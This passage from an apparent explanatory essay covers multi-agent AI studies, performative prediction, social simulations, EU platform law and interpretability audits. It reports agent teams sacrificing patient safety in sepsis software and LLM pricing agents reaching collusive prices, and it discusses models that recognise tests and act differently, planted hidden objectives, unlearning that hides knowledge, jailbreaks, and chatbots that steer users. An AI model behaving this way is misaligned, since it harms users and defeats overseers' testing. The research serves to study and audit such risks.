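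Other markets may work differently. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when only some of them adopted faster pricing technology. It also notes that most studies of algorithmic collusion involve two firms, while theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder with more. Calvano and colleagues' result, however, held when the number of sellers changed. Language models can also reach high prices without instructions to collude, as they did in the experiments by Fish and colleagues that *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on.

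Openness could help more here than it does with a feed. A regulator with every seller's algorithm and a good model of demand could simulate the whole market and see where prices go. But no single firm could supply all the algorithms.

### When a team is less careful than its members

When all the agents in a team run on the same model, none of them faces an unknown rival. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents made up of a manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

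These goals conflict. The test data contained 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Everyone else cost $500, so the average cost was at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Teams sacrificed patients' safety more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only 1 point. On another task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Tests of a single agent therefore didn't predict how a team would behave, and neither did the team's results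 on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, since each programmer was responsible for only one part of the software. Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on patient data and to notice that it missed cases. Team agents that did notice were less likely to fix the problem. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across all five models, but fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted statistically for these three behaviours. The analysis relies on using another language model to interpret the transcripts, and the same behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

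The attempted remedies also support this explanation. Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole program. Developers often want an agent to stay within its assigned task. Someone who knew that the model tended to do this might have foreseen the danger, but only after learning how the manager had divided up the work.

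### Agents that share resources

In Srinivasan's teams, the agents worked on a common task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent its own user and made the agents share a scarce resource, such as a clinic's calendar. They compared these groups with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they could not. Larger groups often left the work undone. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16.

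Direct messages did not always help. In the simulated clinic, where agents could also read shared notes about patients, Opus 5 agents successfully booked urgent patients 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them. Instructions made a larger difference. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere and to act on information from other callers, success rose to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator.

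Some failures came from the platform rather than the model. In another setting, agents placed group orders or made group bookings in which one user had a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. The agent that completed the order was almost always sent the request, but the message reached the text it was working from before it committed in only 47% to 67% of cases. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts, while trying again fixed 46%. Even complete knowledge of Opus 5's internals would not have shown when the platform delivered its messages.

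Accurate information can also make a group do worse than it could. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, agents chose between two servers. At the last decision, nine agents still had a job to finish, and server A could handle six jobs and server B two. If $m$ agents choose A and $b$ choose B, the number of finished jobs is

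$$C(m,b)=\min(m,6)+\min(b,2)$$

Nine agents would finish eight jobs if seven used A and two used B. But the agents had just learned, correctly, that A was working again after a failure. With Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose A, so only six jobs finished.

Ezaki and colleagues then gave the agents numbers without saying what they were for. In some groups every agent received the same number, and in others each received a different one. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents given different numbers spread out across the servers and more jobs finished. Yet overall, they chose each server about as often as before.

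This is possible because a group's result depends on which choices its members make at the same time. Suppose each of nine agents picks A seven times out of nine and B otherwise. If all nine always make the same choice, they finish six jobs when they pick A and two when they pick B, for an average of 5.1. If seven pick A and two pick B every time, they finish eight. An auditor who tested the agents one by one would record the same frequencies in both cases.

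Researchers can discover such problems by running the whole group of agents before anyone deploys it, which they cannot do with the users of a feed. These tests are expensive. One run through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios with Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. The scenarios also fix the users' requests in advance. Real users who noticed their agents kept losing out might tell them to act sooner or to ask for more than the users needed, and the agents would then compete under different conditions from those in the test.

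## How can societal effects be measured, forecast or bounded?

A company can learn how people respond to a new model by deploying it to some of them. In performative prediction, each trial reveals one more point of the distribution map $D(\theta)$. The school district, for example, could announce a dropout forecast of 0.6 in some randomly chosen schools and keep announcing 0.4 in the others. The dropout rates would then show whether the higher forecast raises dropout, perhaps by discouraging people, or lowers it, perhaps by bringing in tutors. A recession or a harsh winter would affect both groups, so the district can attribute the difference between them to the forecast without knowing how the forecast caused it.

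A company can also deploy a new version in stages, first to 1% of users, then to 10%, and so on, measuring the effect each time. This limits the damage if the change is harmful. It also shows whether the effect depends on how many people have the new version.

### Where trials mislead

A trial that gives a new model to only some users may not show what will happen when everyone has it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new feed leads each of its users to write 2 more hostile posts a month. Any user, with or without the feed, writes another 3 if everyone else has it, because she answers what they post. If half of all users get the feed in a trial, they write 3.5 more hostile posts than before and the others write 1.5 more. The company finds a difference of 2 between the groups, but a full launch would add 5 posts per user. A larger trial would give the same wrong answer, because the influence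 of other people raises both groups equally and cancels out of the comparison.

Researchers can reduce this error by randomly assigning whole communities instead of individuals, much as Music Lab kept its worlds separate. On a real platform, though, people have contacts outside their community, and the estimates are less precise because there are far fewer communities than users.

Some effects hardly exist until a system is widely used. Imagine a navigation app with 2,000 users on a road that takes 20 minutes. The app discovers a shortcut that takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every hundred drivers on it:

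| Share of users sent to the shortcut | Drivers on the shortcut | Time on the shortcut | Time saved per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 10.2 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| 10% | 200 | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 50% | 1,000 | 20 minutes | None |
| 100% | 2,000 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes lost |

A company that tested the shortcut on 1% of drivers and then sent everybody there would make its users worse off. Staged deployment would prevent the mistake, since extending a straight line through the first two results shows the benefit disappearing at 50%. Staging works less well when the response has a threshold. Authors may start writing for a new ranking rule only when enough readers have it to make the effort worthwhile, and until then every stage will look harmless.

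A short trial can underestimate slow effects even if the whole population takes part. If people make a tenth of their remaining adjustment each week, a four-week trial captures 34% of the final effect and a six-month trial about 94%. Someone with only the four-week result can't easily tell a small effect that is almost complete from a large one that has barely begun.

A slow effect can also go in the opposite direction from a fast one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research by Liu and colleagues on what happens to borrowers after a bank grants them loans. A borrower who defaults costs the bank money and also becomes poorer. Lending rules meant to treat groups equally can therefore leave a disadvantaged group no better off in the long run than if the bank had simply maximised its profit. In a trial that ended a few months after the loans were approved, the new loans would look like a benefit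 because most of the defaults would not have happened yet.

### How much could a firm change its users?

A regulator may want to know how much influence a company has before the company uses it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this influence. Take $n$ users and a set $\mathcal F$ of changes that the firm could make to its algorithm. Pick some fact about each user, such as how long she watches political videos, and let $c_i(f)$ be the expected distance between that fact for user $i$ now and the same fact if the firm made change $f$. The firm's performative power is

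$$P=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{c_1(f)+c_2(f)+\dots+c_n(f)}{n}$$

It is the average amount users would change under the permitted action that changes them most. The investigator chooses the population, the actions, the outcome and how to measure distance, so a firm can have great power over what people click and little over how they vote.

Because the formula takes the largest effect, the firm's power is at least as large as the measured effect of any single action. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. That study used regression discontinuity to compare advertisements just above and just below the score needed to win the first slot. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised clicks from 233 to 281 per 10,000 appearances, an increase of about 21%.

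To derive a lower bound on power from this, Hardt and colleagues consider swapping the top two items for every user at once. If one person's results do not affect what another person clicks, the average effect of the swap on individuals is also its effect on the population, and $P$ is at least 0.0048. They needed no access to the search engine's code, parameters or objective for this calculation.

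Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, later ran their own experiment to measure the effect of rankings. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and it recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Combining the lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes cut clicks by 66%.

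The experiment was designed around a real dispute. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service, which Google had placed in prominent boxes while demoting its rivals. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the new figures in a thought experiment about such a rival. Suppose that 80% of the traffic that reaches the rival through searches comes from Google, and that in 70% of those visits the rival was among the top two results. They reduce the 66% loss by a fifth to be cautious about the second position. Google could then redirect

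$$0.8\times0.7\times0.8\times0.66\approx 0.30$$

or about 30% of this traffic. The assumed shares matter as much as the experiment, because a search engine that few people use can't redirect much traffic however strongly its users trust the first result.

This method suits clicks on search results unusually well because they happen within seconds and searchers generally can't see what others click. Political opinions are harder to measure, but the same reasoning applies. The experiment that switched users of X's chronological feed to the algorithmic feed moved their opinions by 0.12 standard deviations on average, so X's performative power over those users' opinions was probably at least about that large. This estimate assumes that participants did not influence one another.

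An upper limit on performative power would be more useful for forecasting, because it would cap the average effect of every action in the set. Experiments can't supply one, since some untested action might have a larger effect. Hardt and colleagues derive upper limits from assumptions about how people behave. They use strategic classification, and count as the creators' reward only what the platform offers beyond their next best alternative. If that surplus is $\Delta\gamma$, and one unit of cost buys at most $L$ units of change, then

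$$P\le 2L\,\Delta\gamma$$

Suppose a video platform is worth €20 a month more to its creators than any rival, and each minute by which they lengthen or shorten their usual video costs them €5. Creators would then accept a change of at most $20/5=4$ minutes in either direction to stay on the platform. The platform can't change the average video by more than $2\times4=8$ minutes, because creators might already have moved 4 minutes in one direction and could move to 4 minutes past the original length in the other. This limit holds only if creators are as rational as the model assumes.

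Competition can reduce performative power. In the model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none at equilibrium, under certain conditions on which models they can profitably use. But many firms that each have little power can have a lot together. In another of the paper's models, users spread themselves evenly over $C$ firms, so one firm that changes its algorithm affects only $1/C$ of them. If all the firms made the same change, they would affect every user. So a trial at one firm, even on all its users, may not show what will happen if its rivals copy the change.

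Power is also different from harm, as Hardt and colleagues point out. A firm that can increase the time people spend watching extremist videos by an hour a week can presumably reduce it too, and $P$ doesn't indicate which the firm will do.

### Limits for models nobody has tried

The theory of performative prediction also gives a limit on how badly an untried model can perform. Suppose an institution now uses model $\phi$ and is considering $\theta$. Then

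$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)\;\le\;\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))+L_z\,\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\phi\rVert$$

The first term on the right is the new model's error on today's population, which anyone with the model and the data can calculate. The second term allows for the population's response. It multiplies the distance between the models by the sensitivity $\varepsilon$, which limits how far the data can shift for each unit of distance, and by $L_z$, which limits how much the loss can change for each unit of shift. By the same reasoning, subtracting the second term instead of adding it gives a lower limit.

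In the school district, the current forecast is 0.4, with an error of 0.24, and the sensitivity is 0.5 whether high forecasts discourage people or bring in tutors. The squared error is $(1-\theta)^2$ for a pupil who drops out and $\theta^2$ for any other pupil. These differ by $|1-2\theta|$, so $L_z = |1-2\theta|$ for a forecast of $\theta$.

| Untried forecast | Error on today's pupils | Allowance for their response | Range of possible errors after deployment |
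|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2425 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.240 to 0.245 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.60 |

The ranges can't be any narrower without knowing which kind of response the district will get, because one kind produces the lower figure and the other produces the higher. They are still useful. A forecast of 0.6 would have an error of at least 0.26, which is worse than the current 0.24, so a district that cares only about accuracy can reject it without a trial. A forecast of zero might be much better or much worse, and only a trial or some knowledge of schools could show which.

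Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm by Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses such limits to decide which model to deploy next. Each deployment reveals the data for one more model, which narrows the ranges for models near it. The algorithm can still need many deployments. When people's response is the main source of uncertainty, its guarantee implies that halving the average shortfall from the best model takes about $2^{d+2}$ times as many deployments, where $d$ measures how many dimensions the choice has. The multiple is 8 for one dimension and 4,096 for ten.

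Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of how much a neural network's behavior has changed. Retraining can move a network's parameters far from their old values while barely changing how it ranks posts, and the allowance would then be too large to be useful. Versions of the theory that measure distance between predictions avoid this problem.

The greatest difficulty is finding $\varepsilon$, which by definition must hold for every pair of models, including pairs that nobody has deployed. If the district once raised its forecast from 0.4 to 0.5 and dropout rose by 5 points, then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5. But the state might take over any district that predicts a majority of its pupils will drop out, in which case the response to a forecast of 0.51 would be drastic. No record of lower forecasts could rule this out. As with performative power, trials can establish a minimum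 for how strongly people respond, but a guarantee requires a maximum, which has to come from an assumption about people. The guarantee depends on that assumption being correct, however well anyone understands the model.

An institution can instead build an explicit model of how people respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a result by Lin and Zrnic that splits the error from using such a model into two parts. One part comes from flaws in the model and remains however much data the institution collects, while the other shrinks as data accumulate. When data are scarce, a simple and slightly wrong model of the population can therefore lead to better decisions than a method that relies on almost no assumptions.

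### Simulated platforms

With language models, researchers can build much more elaborate simulations of a population. They can give thousands of simulated users different biographies, connect them in a network and change the platform's rules for all of them at once. This would avoid the main problems of trials, since the new rule applies to every simulated user and the simulation can cover months in hours.

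In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to simulate 500 users based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. The users could write posts about news headlines, repost what they saw and follow one another. Three familiar problems emerged: about 92% of the links between partisans stayed within one party, a tenth of the posts received 90% of all reposts, and more partisan users had slightly more followers.

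Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms in deliberately extreme forms, to see how much each could achieve at most:

| Reform | Main result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Show posts from strangers in order of time | Attention spread much more evenly, but partisan users gained influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention spread somewhat more evenly |
| Favour posts from the other party | Almost no change |
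| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Links across party lines rose from about 8% to 13%, but attention became more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change in the structure of the network |
| Hide biographies | Little change in the structure of the network |

They conclude that the problems may lie in the basic design of social media, where people repost what provokes them and those reposts determine whom others discover and follow. If so, changing the ranking algorithm would do little to fix them. They present this as a starting point for research and acknowledge that such simulations are hard to validate.

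Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) have since found a reason to doubt the pessimistic result. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, they used the same simulation framework but removed a few explicitly partisan statements from the users' private descriptions, such as which politicians they loved or hated, which party they supported and how they had voted. The users kept their ideology and their views about which issues mattered. The network had been almost completely segregated, but after the change users formed links across party lines at rates close to those in studies of real Twitter users. No version matched every real-world figure.

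Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the original descriptions turned survey answers into instructions that always applied. A person who tells a pollster that she dislikes the other party may not think about it for weeks, but a language model reads the statement before every decision. Reforms such as showing simulated users more posts from the other party could hardly have worked if the users' instructions told them to hate that party.

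Details with no political content can also change a simulation's outcome. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers described the same character in prose, in a list or in a table. Changing the format moved the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but by only 1 point with another model. Ye, Cao and colleagues argue that simulations used to recommend policies should face the strictest tests of this kind, since readers may take the results as predictions about real people.

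Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed the field in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and found that many researchers judged their simulations only by whether the behaviour seemed believable, without checking it against reality.

A more recent study made a direct comparison with people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts and replaced two or four of the posts with news from reliable outlets. They compared the results with an experiment in which Yu and colleagues had led YouTube to recommend more news to real people:

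| | Rise in news as a share of the feed | Rise in news as a share of what users engaged with or watched | Rise in engagement per point of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people on YouTube | 12.0 points | 16.3 points | 1.36 |
| Simulated users, two posts | 4.9 points | 6.6 points | 1.33 |
| Simulated users, four posts | 9.9 points | 11.0 points | 1.11 |

Li and colleagues describe the figures in the last column as closely aligned, but this is an easy test. The figure would be 1 if users engaged with news as often as with anything else, and the result for four posts is closer to 1 than to the human result. The two studies also differ in platform, length and the behaviour measured.

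There is no comparable result from people for the simulation's most striking finding. Placing the two news posts at or near the top of the feed raised news from 7.6% to 40.8% of everything the simulated users engaged with. But even in unaltered feeds, these users directed 70% of their likes, comments and other actions at the first three posts, and language models are known to be affected by where information appears in a long text. People also favour the top of a feed, but they do so while scrolling. Li and colleagues warn against relying on the size of this effect, and suggest that researchers publish a simulation's predictions before running the experiment on people.

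Such tests would show whether simulations can replace small, short trials. It is much harder to check whether simulations can predict what happens over years, or when a whole society gets a new system, because experiments on people are missing for those cases.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Some of these rules concern how a recommender system works and others concern what it does to people. Bekavac and Mayer summarise the ones that matter most for recommender systems:

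| Article | Requirement | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of the recommender system in plain language | Mechanism |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks, including risks to elections, public health, minors and fundamental rights | Effects |
| 35 | Reduce those risks | Effects |
| 38 | Offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling | Mechanism |
| 40(3) | Explain the system's design and logic to regulators on request | Mechanism |
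| 40(4) | Give vetted researchers non-public data they need to assess systemic risks | Effects, though the data may reveal mechanisms |

A platform can comply with Article 27 by describing its own software. X, for example, might explain in plain language that predicted replies raise a post's rank. This would help users understand their feeds, but it would include less detail than X's published code, which was not enough to predict the feed's political effects.

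Article 34 has a much more difficult requirement, which is that platforms assess risks every year and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Companies must therefore judge effects that they can't work out from the software alone. A company can respond with evidence from trials, or with a long document that lists possible harms and describes its safeguards. Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning from Meßmer and Degeling that "audit-washing" is likely until there are concrete methods for such assessments.

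Researchers could use Article 40(4) to get some of the missing evidence. They could ask for data on what users saw and did, and Bekavac and Mayer note that nothing in the provision excludes source code. Ordinary records may contain too little variation to separate the algorithm's influence from users' own choices. The records of a platform's own randomised trials would be far more informative. But the right to data doesn't let researchers order a new experiment, so if a company never measured what its users believe, researchers would have to find another way to ask them.

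The Commission did not need to measure effects on society to issue its first fine under the Act. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million because the blue checkmark misled users about which accounts were verified, its advertisement archive was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. By November 2026, according to Bekavac and Mayer, the Commission had also opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok's deployment in the EU. This investigation concerns societal effects more directly and is harder to decide.

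The Google case, brought under competition law, shows that European regulators can act on evidence about effects. Its main technical evidence was an analysis of how a result's position changes the number of clicks it gets. Opinions and elections are harder to measure than clicks, but a regulator enforcing Articles 34 and 35 wouldn't have to predict an election. The regulator could ask which trials a platform ran before changing its feed, how long they lasted, whether they covered whole communities, and whether anyone measured more than engagement.

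## What can interpretability guarantee about a deployed system?

Regulators who ask a platform for its trial results could also ask auditors to examine the inner workings of its models. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of following how an AI model reaches its conclusions. Sharkey and colleagues call this claim false, and it is still false in late 2026, although researchers can explain much more than they could three years ago. Even a company that understood its model completely would have to work out what it could promise about the deployed system based on that understanding.

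### The case for looking inside

Anthropic's chief executive argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) that many of the risks of AI come from our inability to see how models work. Unlike the programmers of ordinary software, the developers of a language model don't design its mechanisms. They only set the conditions of its training, from which the mechanisms emerge, so they can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out.

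Amodei thinks talking to a model is a poor way to find out whether it is deceptive, like looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into doing something its developer has forbidden. People can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but Amodei thinks someone who could see inside the model might be able to block all of them. Companies keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can say how bad its mistakes might be, and Amodei expects better interpretability to help set limits on those mistakes.

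Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, its vulnerability to jailbreaks and many other problems. Developers would scan a model, correct it with further training and scan it again, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. The problems it would look for are all properties of the model. Amodei expects AI to transform the economy but doesn't suggest that the scan would show how. In a footnote, he counts economies among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

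*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that outside auditors need more than the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs, which is mostly all they had been able to do with leading models. White-box access adds the parameters and the activations, which are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. An auditor with this access can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, instead of guessing. She can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability it seems to lack comes back.

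Interpretability can help check whether unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, has worked. After unlearning, a model does badly on questions about the subject, so an auditor who could only ask questions might conclude that the knowledge was gone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined the internals of public models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

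*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum an audit should include, because the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. The two papers are compatible, since an audit can require black-box testing and still need more. But the guarantee fails if a model can recognise a test and behaves differently during it. The same paper notes that stronger forms of access bring an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, but an auditor who did so would still not know how people will use it.

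### Finding a planted flaw

Researchers can test interpretability tools by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the tools help people find it. In an exercise that Amodei describes, a "red team" gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" tried to find out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of those teams made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help, but not that the teams needed them to find the flaw.

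A later experiment, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), compared investigators who had a natural language autoencoder with others who did not. This tool consists of two copies of a language model, trained as a pair. The first turns an activation $h$ into an English description, and the second receives only that description and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation. Training brings $\hat h$ closer to $h$, which favours descriptions that preserve the information in the activation.

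The researchers had AI agents use these descriptions to investigate a model that had been deliberately misaligned. These agents did better than agents using the comparison methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data. The descriptions also helped in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was in a test but its written answers did not mention this. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

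Researchers can plant flaws in models to measure how often a method finds them, but the result may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 out of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that a scan detects 90% of those 200 without raising false alarms. The 800 sound models pass the scan along with 20 flawed ones, so 2.4% of the models that pass have a hidden objective. If accidental objectives are harder to find and the scan detects only half, 100 flawed models pass, and they make up 11% of the models that pass. Researchers could measure the detection rate for accidental flaws only if they already knew which models had them.

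### The field in late 2026

Some leading research teams have turned away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could tackle directly, using experiments to measure its progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, cited Anthropic's work on models that recognise when they are being tested, in which a simple method of adjusting activations had been more effective than complex ones.

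Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that capable models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss something important. Another is that Claude and other systems have done things their developers did not want, including attacking real computer systems, and investigators need to find out why.

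When Sharkey and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, few interpretability tools were in practical use for safety. Lindsey's account suggests that this has changed, at least at Anthropic. The new priorities are also compatible with Amodei's target for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, because a method can detect a problem without explaining the whole model. But detecting most problems does not guarantee that a model has none.

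Researchers have become more optimistic about understanding a model's smallest parts. Many neurons, the individual units of a network, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Most researchers concluded that networks mix concepts together, and trained additional models called sparse autoencoders to separate them. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet this way. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

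Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that neurons were understandable all along. The paper counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary checks of one open model, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on how strongly a neuron must respond before the response counts. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as units whose behaviour researchers can summarise briefly and predict.

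Other groups have reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a description in terms of neurons could be as sparse as one from sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

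An auditor who knows what each neuron does must still work out how the neurons act together. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to process each token if average prediction error may rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A small rise in average error can also hide a large change in rare cases, so an auditor who studied only the needed neurons could miss dangerous behaviour that the full model shows on a few inputs.

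### Promises about models and promises about people

Suppose that interpretability eventually overcomes all these problems. A company could then make some promises about its chatbot with confidence, while others would still depend on things outside it:

| What the promise is about | Example | What interpretability contributes | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The chatbot has no hidden objective | A search for the objective itself, even if the chatbot would deny having one | The search would find any such objective, and the company deploys the same model that auditors examined |
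| Behaviour on stated inputs | The chatbot never recommends an overdose of any medicine on a list | An explanation that covers wordings nobody has tested | The explanation is correct for the whole range, and no other software changes the answers |
| A population | The chatbot will not increase the number of poisonings next year | A better estimate of how the chatbot will answer the questions people ask | Assumptions about how many people will ask, what they will do with the answers, how they will influence one another and what they would have done without the chatbot |

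In practice, people mostly want promises of the first two kinds. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, lists questions people would like to ask about an AI model, such as whether it has an objective it would not admit to and whether it treats users differently after inferring something about their identity. Steinhardt proposes to answer them with another AI system, trained on a large and varied collection of experiments on that model.

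This plan relies on researchers being able to run a model as often as their budget allows, restart it from the same state and change one thing at a time. Social forecasters can't rerun a country's history to see how it would have responded to a different chatbot. An equivalent collection of experiments on societies would be tiny, and most of it would concern older AI systems.

### Inputs that nobody has tested

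Advocates of interpretability argue, with good reason, that it adds to outside testing because understanding a mechanism lets us predict cases nobody has tried. Imagine a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 99 and starts again from zero when the sum passes 99. A tester who has checked 5,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs knows nothing for certain about the rest. A researcher who has shown that the network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles can predict the answers for all 10,000, provided that the explanation is exact.

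This reply succeeds for behaviour on stated inputs. It is why the mediation argument, which holds that a model influences people only through its outputs, does not make interpretability useless in practice. Sharkey and colleagues also discuss claims that a model contains no mechanism for some harmful behaviour, which would be stronger than a report that testers never saw the behaviour.

The same reasoning does not extend to populations, because a model's mechanism determines its answer to an untested prompt but not the public's response to an untested deployment.

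People can also use a system in ways that a guarantee doesn't cover. If a guarantee covers 99.9% of a chatbot's billion daily requests, a million requests a day fall outside it. That number may grow if people find new uses for the chatbot, as they did when they began asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Sharkey and colleagues raise the related difficulty that formal proofs of safety are of limited help when nobody can model the environment in which a system will act.

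### Can internals show that a system steers its users?

A system can lower its prediction error by changing people instead of learning more about them. In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues studied this possibility under the name "hidden incentives". Training could favour a system that influences its users even if the developer never intended it to. Could an auditor who saw inside the model tell whether this had happened?

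Interpretability could sometimes reveal a harmful objective before its effects are measured. For example, a chatbot might internally represent that a lonely user will come back more often, and choose answers that discourage the user from seeing friends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests suggest that interpretability methods can find a planted objective, and the chatbot's objective might be no different in principle. A regulator who learned of it would have good reason to act without waiting to count the friendships the chatbot had harmed.

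But a system can steer people without containing any plan to do so. Suppose the school district tries forecasts of 0, 0.4 and 0.6 in successive years and keeps the one with the lowest error. If low forecasts discourage pupils, the forecast of 0 has the lowest error, because announcing it makes the pupils easier to predict. Yet the model is just the number 0, with no representation of pupils and no intention to influence them. Inspecting it would not show whether the district selected 0 this way or a programmer typed it by mistake.

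The evidence of steering in this case is in how the district chose the model. The same can happen when a technology company tests several versions of a feed and keeps the one whose users return most often. Even if each version learned only to predict clicks, this selection would favor versions that changed users' habits. An auditor therefore needs to know what the company measured and which versions it rejected. Casper and colleagues call access to such information "outside-the-box" access, which covers a system's training data and methods, its deployment details and the company's internal evaluation findings. This access may be more useful for detecting this type of steering than access to the model's parameters.

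Knowing that a system is intended to influence people is also not enough to predict how much it will. The researchers who ran the eight-week experiment with covert persuasion wrote the chatbot's instructions themselves but still overestimated how many users would encounter its argument. X's feed shifted some users' opinions even though its ranking formula had no political aim. Failing to find a steering objective is therefore only weak evidence that a model will have no effect, although finding one is a good reason to correct the model.

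### Reading a model's picture of its users

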